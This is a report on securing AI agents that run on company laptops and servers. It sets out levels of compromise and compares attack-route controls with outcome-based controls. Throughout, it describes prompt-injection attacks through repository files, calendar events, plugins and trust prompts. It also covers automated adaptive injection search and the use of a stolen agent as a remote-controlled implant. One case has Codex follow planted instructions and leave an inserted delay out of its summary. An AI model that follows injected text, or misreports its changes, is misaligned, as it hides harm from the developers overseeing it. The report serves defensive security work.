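# Defence in depth and outcome-based controls for compromised AI agents on enterprise hosts

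## What is a compromised agent, and what are the two approaches?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent edits files, runs commands, queries databases and sends messages, sometimes for dozens of steps between one human instruction and the next. Many agents now run on company laptops and servers under the accounts of the employees who start them, so an attacker who gains influence over an agent also gains some of the employee's access.

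Defenders can restrict the routes by which attackers gain influence over an agent, for instance by screening what it reads and vetting the plugins it loads. They can also restrict the effects attackers want, so that customer records stay inside the company, or a payment stops at a limit, even while an attacker is directing the agent.

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a definition that can be tested on a Windows machine: the software reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines both meet these conditions, but the script has no installer,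 so it does not appear in inventories of installed products.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes text in and returns text. Everything else goes through the harness, the program that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent that runs in a terminal, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. Each tool's result is added to the model's input, which the model uses to choose the next step.

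The model and the harness often run in different places. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes a "locally managed" harness that executes commands and file operations on the enterprise's own device while the model runs remotely at the provider. From here on, "host" means the laptop, server or container on which the harness or its tools run.

Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as a search over support tickets or a function that writes to a database. It need not run on a separate machine, because the harness can start it as an ordinary process on the laptop. The MCP specification equates tools with arbitrary code execution, and the MCP documentation states that a local file server runs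 with the permissions of the user's account. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Developers adopted agents first, so this figure is a poor guide to the rest of the workforce.

The last part is authority, which is where most of the problems start. Anthropic states that an agent running in the user's terminal can do whatever the user can do from the command line. If an employee's account can open the payroll folder, the agent's tools usually can too, even if nobody decided that the agent should read it. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) uses the older security term "ambient authority" for access that a program has because of where it runs. Goel defines an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), for model, tools, execution environment and privileges, and attributes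 the risk to the gap between P and the minimum the task needs. Least privilege closes that gap by giving a program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Goel writes about agents in the cloud, but an agent on a laptop inherits access in the same way.

An agent's reach can also extend beyond the laptop. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Defender security product. A desktop assistant with no cloud permissions of its own shares a device with an Amazon cloud account, and through that account it can reach stored data, virtual machines and an encryption key.

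### Four levels of local compromise

An agent is locally compromised when an attacker steers it on its host, alters its harness, or runs code under the same user account or as administrator. This excludes damage an agent does without an attacker, such as by misreading a request or using a tool it did not need. A defence against one kind of compromise may be worthless against another, so this report numbers them, in an order of its own that does not come from a standard.

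At level 1 the attacker steers the model through prompt injection, which means putting text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as instructions. The attacker needs no access to the machine, only the ability to write something the agent will later open. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists code repositories, proposed code changes and MCP responses among the places such text can appear. Goel built a minimal agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, placed injected instructions in repository files, and saw the agent act outside its task in nine of ten undefended runs. These runs show that the failure is easy to produce in a purpose-built agent, but they don't measure how often it happens in a commercial product. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton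 (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports that attack success rates keep falling as models improve but have not reached zero.

An attacker at level 1 can only influence the agent's choices. Each resulting action still passes through the harness and is subject to any approval prompts and restrictions it applies.

At level 2, the attacker has altered the harness itself, through its configuration, a plugin or an extension, so the defender can no longer rely on the restrictions that held at level 1. Agents read standing instructions and settings from files, some of which name programs that the harness starts automatically, such as MCP servers or "hooks", which are commands that run when a set event occurs. NVIDIA's red team warns that hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent. An altered settings file takes effect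 every time the agent starts, whereas a malicious web page matters only while it is in the model's input. The level 1 restrictions may also be set in these same files. In Claude Code, for example, settings determine which commands run without asking the user. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* makes the general point that a layer built for modification cannot reliably enforce limits on its own modification.

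At level 3, the attacker's own code runs under the user's account. The attacker may have gained access without involving AI, for example through a stolen password or a malicious download. They can read the user's files and use the user's open sessions directly, so the agent is just one of several convenient tools available to them. The remaining protection is the operating system's separation between this user and all others, including the administrator.

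At level 4, the attacker has administrator rights and can interfere with the software meant to detect the attack. This includes endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records process, file and network activity on a host and raises alerts. Vendors and researchers disagree about who, if anyone, must fix agent weaknesses that an attacker can exploit only from level 3 or 4.

The levels rank control over the machine rather than damage. Injected text that reaches an agent with production credentials can do a company far more damage than full administrator access to an empty test laptop. Damage can also vary within level 1. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that achieves little against a tightly sandboxed agent could cause a data leak if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

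Attackers can also move to a higher level. A steered agent goes from level 1 to level 2 if it can write to its own configuration, or to level 3 if it installs a package containing hostile code.

### Two kinds of control

An attack vector is the route by which an attacker gains influence, such as a web page, a plugin or a stolen password. A vector-based control is meant to detect or close such a route. One example is a classifier, a second model trained on known injection attempts, which scans incoming text before the agent acts on it. Another is a directory of vetted tools for employees to connect to their agents. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers use both.

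An outcome-based control blocks, limits or detects a harmful effect, whatever caused it. The standard example is restricting egress, the network traffic leaving a host or a company network. If a proxy outside the agent's control forwards requests only to approved destinations, an attacker has few places to send stolen data. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection because an attacker who has captured the agent must still get the data out, although the control doesn't prevent the injection itself. A second example, from OpenAI, is a payment system that enforces its own threshold, refusing any transfer above it regardless of why it was requested.

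The two approaches can usually be told apart by asking whether a control would still work if the attacker used a route nobody had thought of. The payment threshold would still work, but the classifier probably would not.

Some controls are outcome-based against one kind of compromise but vector-based against another. NVIDIA's red team considers it mandatory to block agents from writing to agent configuration files. Against injected text, this control is outcome-based, because it prevents the write regardless of what text prompted it. Against the altered harness of level 2, it is vector-based, because it blocks one way of altering the harness but leaves others, such as a plugin that was already malicious when it arrived. EDR also combines the two approaches, since it can alert on a known malicious file (the vector) or an unusual bulk transfer (the outcome).

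NVIDIA distinguishes behavioural controls, which guide what an agent tries, from infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. This distinction only partly overlaps with the one between vector-based and outcome-based controls. For example, an operating system that loads only approved extensions is an infrastructure control, but it acts on a vector. An instruction telling the model never to email customer data concerns an outcome, but it is not an outcome-based control in the sense above because it relies on the compromised model to obey it. An outcome-based control has to stop or expose the effect even when the model has gone wrong. Where the control must sit to survive each level of compromise is a separate question.

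### Where defence in depth fits

Defence in depth means arranging several controls so that harm requires more than one of them to fail. It can be combined with controlling outcomes, though people sometimes present the two as alternatives. Defence in depth concerns how many controls there are and how they fit together, while the distinction between vectors and outcomes concerns what each control targets. A layered defence could consist entirely of outcome-based controls, such as an egress proxy, a payment threshold and a rule that production changes need a second person, or entirely of vector-based ones, such as three injection classifiers in a row.

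Those three classifiers might also protect little better than one. Suppose two filters each miss one malicious document in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one malicious document in a hundred gets past both. If both filters use the same underlying model and miss the same documents, one in ten still gets through, and the second filter adds no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several controls at once. On a laptop, the obvious common cause is the machine. If an approval prompt, a command filter and an activity log all run inside the harness, one successful alteration of the harness can remove all three.

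Hardly anyone in this literature argues for a single layer of defence. OpenAI tells security teams that no one layer can establish that an action is safe, and the Frontier Model Forum treats limits on an agent's access as part of a defence-in-depth approach. The disagreement is about where to direct further effort and which control a company may rely on alone when the others have failed. On the second question, the Forum advises against relying on injection detection alone, and OpenAI holds that advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews a proposed action, should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

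It is still reasonable to keep spending on blocking attack vectors. A blocked injection does no further harm, while an attack stopped only at the last boundary may already have read sensitive data, corrupted a day's work or occupied an analyst for a night. Outcome-based controls also restrict honest users. An agent that can reach only approved sites is less useful for research, and OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards tools the company does not govern.

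### What an attacker could still do

OpenAI defines three quantities for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

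OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. If a person must approve each message, the most the agent can do through that channel on its own is write a draft. The blast radius is larger, because the agent has still read the records, and they might leave by any other permitted path.

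Vendors use the term "blast radius" differently. Shteinberg uses an agent's "potential blast radius" to mean the resources and identities within its reach, which is closer to what OpenAI calls the reachable surface. The difference matters when a company reports its numbers, because better controls lower only one of the two measures.

OpenAI offers no formula for any of the three. Estimating the effective blast radius in particular requires judging which controls will hold, which depends on the level of compromise. For example, an approval prompt inside the harness reduces the blast radius of injected text but may do nothing once the attacker has rewritten the harness. One laptop can therefore have four different blast radii, one for each level.

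### A parser bug

OpenAI's guide also gives an example in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets structured input. The agent has permission to read the private repository that holds the code, run company-approved tests, and submit its fix as a draft pull request, a proposed change awaiting review. Text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved dependency (a package of outside code) and disable a security test.

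In OpenAI's account, the agent's instructions are a weak defence, and the outcome depends on other controls. Dependency and repository policies block the unsafe changes. The agent is authorised to propose a fix but not to merge it. Egress controls and activity records help the security team contain and investigate the attempt. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production.

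The developer's laptop may also hold a credential for the company's cloud account, left there from other work. NVIDIA's red team notes that developer machines commonly contain such secrets. The agent doesn't need the credential to fix the parser, but its tools can read it, so the reachable surface now includes everything the credential gives access to. The repository's protections don't apply there, and the egress proxy may not help much, because a company whose developers work in the cloud has probably approved the cloud provider as a destination. If the credential permits deletion and the cloud service requires no second approval, the maximum completed effect grows from a bad draft to lost data.

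The usual remedy is a task-scoped credential, a short-lived token valid only for one task's resources and actions. For the parser bug, the token would allow access to one repository and nothing in the cloud. This would limit the agent at level 1. But if the unapproved dependency were installed and its code ran under the developer's account, that code could search the disk for the old cloud credential without involving the agent.

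## Does securing the agent matter if the attacker already has the machine?

In the parser example, hostile code running under the developer's account could find an old cloud credential without using the agent. Agent vendors often generalize from cases like this, arguing that code running as the user already has every power the agent has on the machine. They conclude that protecting the agent against such code takes nothing away from the attacker, and that a weakness only such code can exploit is not a security flaw. This is the equivalence argument, which holds that control of the account is equivalent to control of the agent.

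The argument is older than AI agents. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, sometimes hear from people who compromised Chrome by planting a malicious library on the device or changing its configuration. The *Chrome Security FAQ* says that no application can defend against someone who can run software with the privileges of the user's account. They can replace program files, change settings and read any data the account owns. The FAQ calls this "total control over your device", which slightly overstates it for a managed company laptop, where an ordinary account normally can't alter the administrator's files.

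According to the FAQ, an employee who bypasses the company's browser policies has usually not found a security bug, because Chromium does not by default treat those policies as a security boundary. The same bypass may count as a security bug on ChromeOS, where the browser is more deeply integrated with the operating system and can give stronger guarantees. The developers also suggest that people worried about others getting hold of their computer store fewer passwords and cookies in the browser. So even for Chromium, what an intruder gains depends partly on where a rule is enforced and on what the program has left on the disk.

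### Disputes in which the attacker already runs code

On a Mac, Claude Code keeps its login credentials in the Keychain, macOS's encrypted store for secrets. An application can reserve a Keychain entry for itself, so that macOS asks for the user's password before another program can read it. According to Silverfort's *Skipping the lock*, Claude Code's entry lacks this protection in practice, and any program running as the user can read it without a prompt. The entry includes a long-lived token, which a thief can exchange for new access until someone revokes it. It also holds the tokens for any MCP servers the user has connected, which may give access to the company's source code or internal documents. Silverfort sells identity security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but Anthropic reviewed a draft and raised no factual concerns.

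Silverfort reported the weakness on 25 June 2026 and says Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes later. Anthropic gave the equivalence argument, saying that it fully trusts processes running as the same user, so locking out some of them adds no meaningful boundary. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) explains that hostile code could wait for the agent to use the token, or capture the password as the user typed it into the prompt.

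Silverfort replied that Anthropic's own desktop application does reserve its Keychain entry, on the same operating system and for the same user. After a further review in July, Anthropic kept its classification but told Silverfort that it was tracking a tighter access rule as a defence-in-depth improvement worth making. Expert Insights points out that this complicates Anthropic's position, because the rule would not be worth adding if it gave no protection. Anthropic could still hold that the rule helps somewhat but that its absence is not a vulnerability. The additions and changes listed in Anthropic's release notes for 30 October to 10 November 2026 do not include a change to the Keychain entry, though an earlier release may have contained one.

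The weaker view seems right for real thieves, who are often in a hurry. The equivalence argument depends on the attacker having time to wait for a password. A malicious installer that runs once, copies whatever it can find and exits doesn't have that time, so a Keychain prompt would stop it from taking this entry. Expert Insights describes this kind of theft as the most common.

NVIDIA's red team and OpenAI had a milder version of the same disagreement. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in an isolated environment without internet access. The team built a malicious software library that planted a file of standing instructions for the agent. When a developer then asked Codex to change a greeting, it followed the planted file instead and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. Codex's summary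 of its proposed change didn't mention the delay.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the change in the code. NVIDIA answered that attackers could use AI to adapt their methods and that manual review has limits. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the library was already running code, but maintains that redirecting the agent adds a new dimension to supply-chain attacks.

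The library did gain from using the agent, because a change written into the developer's own source would remain after the developer removed the library. The library could perhaps have edited the source directly, in which case the agent mainly helped conceal the change by presenting it as the work the developer had asked for. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later OpenAI release, from August 2026, that restricts a related risk by blocking the use of credentials in repositories the user has not trusted. The restriction covers credentials rather than instruction files, and nothing links the release to NVIDIA's report.

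### Disputes in which the attacker supplies only text or a folder

The equivalence argument cannot settle disputes about attackers who start with no code on the machine. In three such disputes, Anthropic relied on the user's consent instead.

In the first case, LayerX, a browser security company, asked Claude Desktop to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained instructions from the researchers, and Claude passed these to an installed extension that could run commands. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains that desktop extensions run without a sandbox, so text in a calendar event was enough to take the attacker from level 1 to level 3. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

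Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the victim has deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI products need deep access to sensitive data to be useful, but their vendors don't see themselves as responsible if that data is compromised. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures which layer. LayerX knew of no fix when it published in February 2026.

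LayerX and Anthropic partly disagree about the attack. LayerX describes it as running with no confirmation prompt, and Anthropic attributes the missing prompt to an earlier choice by the user. If Anthropic is right, a more cautious user would have had a chance to refuse. But approving a tool is not the same as approving a stranger's instructions to it, and the prompt would help only if the user noticed that the instructions came from a stranger.

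Anthropic has accepted other reports of prompt injection through extensions. Koi Security found flaws in three of Anthropic's own desktop extensions, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* gives their verified severity as high (8.9). The most likely explanation for the different treatment is that the flaws Koi found were in individual extensions Anthropic had written, whereas LayerX exploited a combination of tools the user had chosen.

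When a developer first opens a folder, coding agents ask whether to trust it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) shows that accepting this prompt could let a downloaded repository immediately start its own MCP servers with the user's full rights, before the model had done anything. Adversa found the same behaviour in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, all of which preselected "yes". Gemini CLI listed the servers by name and Cursor CLI gave a general warning about them, but Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only about the folder. When Claude Code ran unattended on a build server, nobody saw a prompt.

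Anthropic replied that a user who trusts a folder consents to its entire configuration. It had fixed an earlier flaw, reported by Check Point Research, because in that case the servers started before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic considered the boundary to be working as designed when the servers started after the answer.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that the project's configuration could run code and offered to open the folder with MCP servers disabled. The newer prompt did neither. Adversa also found the warnings inconsistent, because users saw a red warning with refusal preselected when a repository tried to turn off the agent's permission prompts, but not when it started its own programs. Anthropic answered that the two settings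 act on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is defence in depth on one and doesn't show that the other lacks a boundary.

A later report, Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), concerns how long trust lasts. In its scenario, a project's maintainer trusted the project folder months ago and now wants to review a stranger's proposed change. Opening Claude Code on that change runs the stranger's configuration without a new trust prompt. Anthropic replied that trust covers anything the user later checks out into the folder, as it does in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The researcher agreed that this was the design but argued that the harness should instead record a fingerprint of each configuration file when the user grants trust, and ask again if a file changes. The researcher conceded that some users would click through the new prompt and that an attacker with local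 access could tamper with the record.

By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, with an exception for some sessions. The documentation doesn't date the prompt, so readers can't tell from it whether a repository can still approve its own servers, which was Adversa's complaint. Anthropic tightened a related control on 6 November. According to its release notes, an extra folder added to a session can register plugin sources only after the user accepts a trust prompt for that folder.

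The company's bug bounty rules are similar. In the 7 May 2026 version, Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for commands, but excludes dependency hijacking and compromises involving an insider. If a user lets the agent edit files without asking, and other software then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible. The May version doesn't include the exclusion for locally stored credentials that Anthropic cited to Silverfort in June, so the company may have added it in between. These rules determine which reports Anthropic pays for. A customer still bears the loss from an excluded attack, and its security team can use the exclusions as a list of risks to cover by other means.

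### What the agent adds for an intruder

Even where the equivalence argument correctly describes what an intruder could do, an agent may make the work quicker or harder to notice.

Agents can leave secrets on a machine that would not otherwise be there. Claude Code asks before running most shell commands, and when a user chose not to be asked again, it could save the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro found about 104,000 copies of this file in public repositories. Of these, 1,122 (roughly one in a hundred) contained at least one real secret. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, and the rate on private laptops could be quite different. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company was looking into how to prevent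 this, and that when the agent creates the file, it tells the version-control system to ignore it.

Any program running as the user could read that file, as the equivalence argument predicts, but a password would be there only because the agent had saved it. Sometimes an intruder doesn't need the user's account. Netwrix, a security vendor that examined 14 AI tools, found that Claude Code's credential file could be readable by every process on the machine when the agent ran in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows.

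Darktrace, which sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, used a simulated company network to test what an intruder could do with the agent itself. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers began with a compromised Linux machine and the user's Claude credentials. They gave Claude Code nine jobs in plain English through a storage feature of Anthropic's platform, and the model worked out the commands. The agent mapped the network, obtained access to another account and sent a 1 GB file to Anthropic's file service. Every job and result went through the address that Claude Code normally contacts. The technique exploits no vulnerability in the platform, and Darktrace has not seen it in real attacks.

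This test demonstrates the advantage of disguise best. A company that uses Claude Code has to allow traffic to Anthropic, so a list of approved destinations would not have stopped the stolen file from leaving. The agent plausibly saves an attacker effort, but Darktrace did not compare it with a person using ordinary tools. The agent contributed least to persistence, the intruder's ability to stay on the machine, because an ordinary operating-system service kept restarting Claude Code, and an intruder could use such a service to restart any other program.

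Hardening the installed agent might not have helped much here, because an attacker who can run code as the user could probably install a second copy and configure it as they liked. Restrictions on the provider account look more useful. Tim Bazalgette of Darktrace told Help Net Security that a standard API key gives access to the storage feature, but credentials issued by an OAuth sign-in do not.

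### Where the argument holds

The equivalence argument is most convincing at level 4. An attacker with administrator rights can replace the agent or rewrite its settings, so no restriction enforced on the laptop is reliable. Limits that other machines enforce, such as a payment threshold on a server, are unaffected.

At level 3 the operating system still protects some things from the intruder. Adversa AI recommends that companies install Claude Code's security settings as an administrator-controlled file, which a downloaded repository cannot override. A hostile program without administrator rights shouldn't be able to edit that file either. But the file protects only the machine it is on. Silverfort copied a stolen credential to a second computer and wrote its own settings there. Silverfort quotes Anthropic's description of managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary".

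The argument is much weaker when the attacker has altered the agent's configuration but cannot yet run code, which is where Adversa's attacker starts. That attacker reaches level 3 only if the agent runs the programs named in a settings file. The argument does not apply to injected text, because the attacker lacks the user's powers and is trying to use them through the agent.

### A component that its designers assume is hostile

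Chromium's developers decline to defend the browser against an attacker who is using the user's own account, but they do plan for one who has broken into part of the browser. In their security documentation, as of 2024, they assume that an attacker may take over a renderer, the process that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen, and run any code inside it. Like an agent, a renderer constantly handles material written by strangers.

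In Chrome, a sandbox limits what a hijacked renderer can touch on the machine, and a more privileged browser process checks its requests. Site Isolation puts different websites in separate renderers, so the browser process knows which site each renderer may act for. If a hijacked renderer requests another site's saved passwords, the browser process checks the request against its own records instead of relying on the renderer's claim. Chromium treats newly discovered holes in this protection as security bugs and may pay for reports of them.

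This protection had known gaps. On Android, Chrome gave only some sites their own renderer because resources were limited. Chrome also did not yet prevent a hijacked renderer from sending certain protected cookies with requests to other sites.

Chromium's two positions are compatible because the renderer does not control the browser process, whereas the user's account controls everything in the browser. Chromium also makes an equivalence argument about Chrome's developer tools, which can read the cookies and run scripts for every site within the inspected page. An attacker who controlled the tools' interface would already have everything that the separation between sites protects, so Chromium sees no practical gain in treating that interface as untrustworthy.

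A coding agent with all of a developer's access is in much the same position as those developer tools. To contain it like a renderer, a company has to give it less access than the developer has and enforce that limit somewhere the agent cannot change. In Claude Code's manual mode, the boundary around the working folder is a permission prompt, and Anthropic warns that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Restricting commands at the operating system level requires turning on the sandbox.

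Anthropic's cloud sessions are closer to the renderer model. The agent works in a virtual machine that never receives the user's credential for GitHub, the service that hosts the code. A proxy outside the machine attaches the credential to each permitted request and rejects others, including any attempt to delete a branch. An attacker who took over the virtual machine could still submit malicious code to any branch that GitHub allowed the session to update, but the only GitHub credential they could steal would be a short-lived one for that session.

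## How much do controls on the ways in achieve?

The proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions limits the damage after an attacker has compromised the agent, whereas controls on the ways in are meant to prevent the compromise. Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and companies screen what the agent reads. Harnesses prompt the user before loading a project's settings, and marketplaces review plugins and pin their versions.

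Test scores for these controls are hard to interpret unless you know whether the attacker could adapt and how many attempts the test allowed. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds, revises the attack and tries again.

### Training the model

A model receives the user's request and the web page it is meant to summarise as a single stream of text, so it has to learn which parts to obey. Developers train it on tasks whose material contains injected instructions, and reward it for finishing the user's task and ignoring those instructions.

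Training on a fixed collection of attacks has worked badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents do office tasks while an attacker plants text in the results their tools return. MetaSecAlign had a reported failure rate of 2% against the benchmark's static attacks, but it failed in 96% of cases against an adaptive attack.

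OpenAI now trains its models against an attacker that adapts. The attacker, an internal model called GPT-Red, earns a reward when one of its injections works, while the models it attacks earn a reward for resisting and finishing their task. As those models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

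The second figure is weak evidence about other attackers, because Sol had trained against this one. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against freshly generated attacks made models robust, but only to the kinds of attack used in training.

### Screening what the agent reads

An input classifier scores each document, and the harness withholds any document whose score passes a threshold. Most of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested were small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known injections.

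A strict classifier also blocks legitimate material. With no defence, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74% for useful work on AgentDojo. The PIGuard classifier stopped every static attack but reduced that score to 39%. With PromptGuard, a more permissive classifier, the agent scored 72%, but 26% of static attacks succeeded, compared with 30% with no defence.

Effective injections can be hard to detect because they need not look hostile. Many successful ones read like routine notes about company procedure, and a classifier given such a note without its context has little basis for flagging it.

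### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the most thorough test of these defences under adaptive attack. It covers 12 published defences, most of them aimed at prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

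Their main automated attack on agents was a search for injections that worked. One model proposed an injection, the defended agent processed it, and another model scored how close the injection had come to succeeding. The first model then used the score and the agent's response to improve the injection. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, but where it succeeded, the median number ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence.

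The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios attempted by both the participants and the automated search, the participants collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%.

These attackers had unusually good information. The search attack had access to a classifier's confidence score, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Someone who emails an injection to a company normally sees none of this. Most attempts also failed. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and flags any action that recurs. In the contest's MELON challenge, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any one of the six models it protected.

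The results show that a determined attacker with feedback can beat these defences, but not that a typical attack will. The classifiers did slow the search. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries with no defence, 30 with Protect AI's classifier and 46 with PIGuard.

High scores against static attacks can be misleading. In the paper's clearest example, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every static attack, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. The researchers did not test designs that separate untrusted data from actions, because their attacks would have been bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

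### Results from 2026

Models have improved since then. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for its Opus 5 model on a prompt injection test from Gray Swan, an AI security company. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 attempts for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

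The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a test of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and the use of graphical interfaces. The attacks appear to be a fixed set. If so, the 15 attempts are 15 different attacks and the attacker does not learn from failures, which makes the test static by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, although the attacks are strong.

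How much a model appears to have improved can depend on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections. On Gray Swan's test, which places injections in content the agent reads, Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models did well, but the two results still suggest that much of Sol's improvement did not carry over to a different kind of attack.

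Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that companies can run themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these as 15 different attacks, so this too looks like a test without adaptive attacks. A company that chooses its model on price or convenience could therefore get almost no resistance at this layer.

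Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed rate is lower, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

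The success rate of attacks also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. A single figure for the model would hide this difference between tasks, whether or not the attacker learned from each failure.

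Anthropic's best result is for Opus 5 working in a web browser. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. With one safeguard scanning what the model read and another reviewing risky actions before they ran, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Space Lab's account omits the number of attempts per scenario and whether the attacker adapted. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

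Even a low success rate is a problem for companies whose agents read a lot of outside material. At 0.2% per attempt, a thousand injected emails would produce about two successes. Most real injections are probably weaker than those Gray Swan selected, but the attacker needs only one to work.

Research on a related problem gives another reason to distrust single-attempt scores. Cisco tested 15 models against users who tried to talk them out of their own rules, which is a direct attack rather than an injection through content. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 failed a low single-digit percentage of the time against one-off prompts, but almost 25% of the time when the attacker could adapt over a conversation. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than against single prompts, so the models' ranking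 changed too.

### Trust prompts and plugin review

Plugins and project settings can put an attacker's code on a machine without deceiving the model, so injection training and text classifiers do little to prevent it.

A trust prompt works only if the harness waits for the user's answer before it loads anything in the folder. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-2JJV-QF24-VFM4* (2025) describes how versions of Claude Code before 1.0.39 could run plugin code from a folder before the user had answered. The flaw affected users of newer versions of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. Anthropic fixed it, but the user must still judge a folder they have only just opened.

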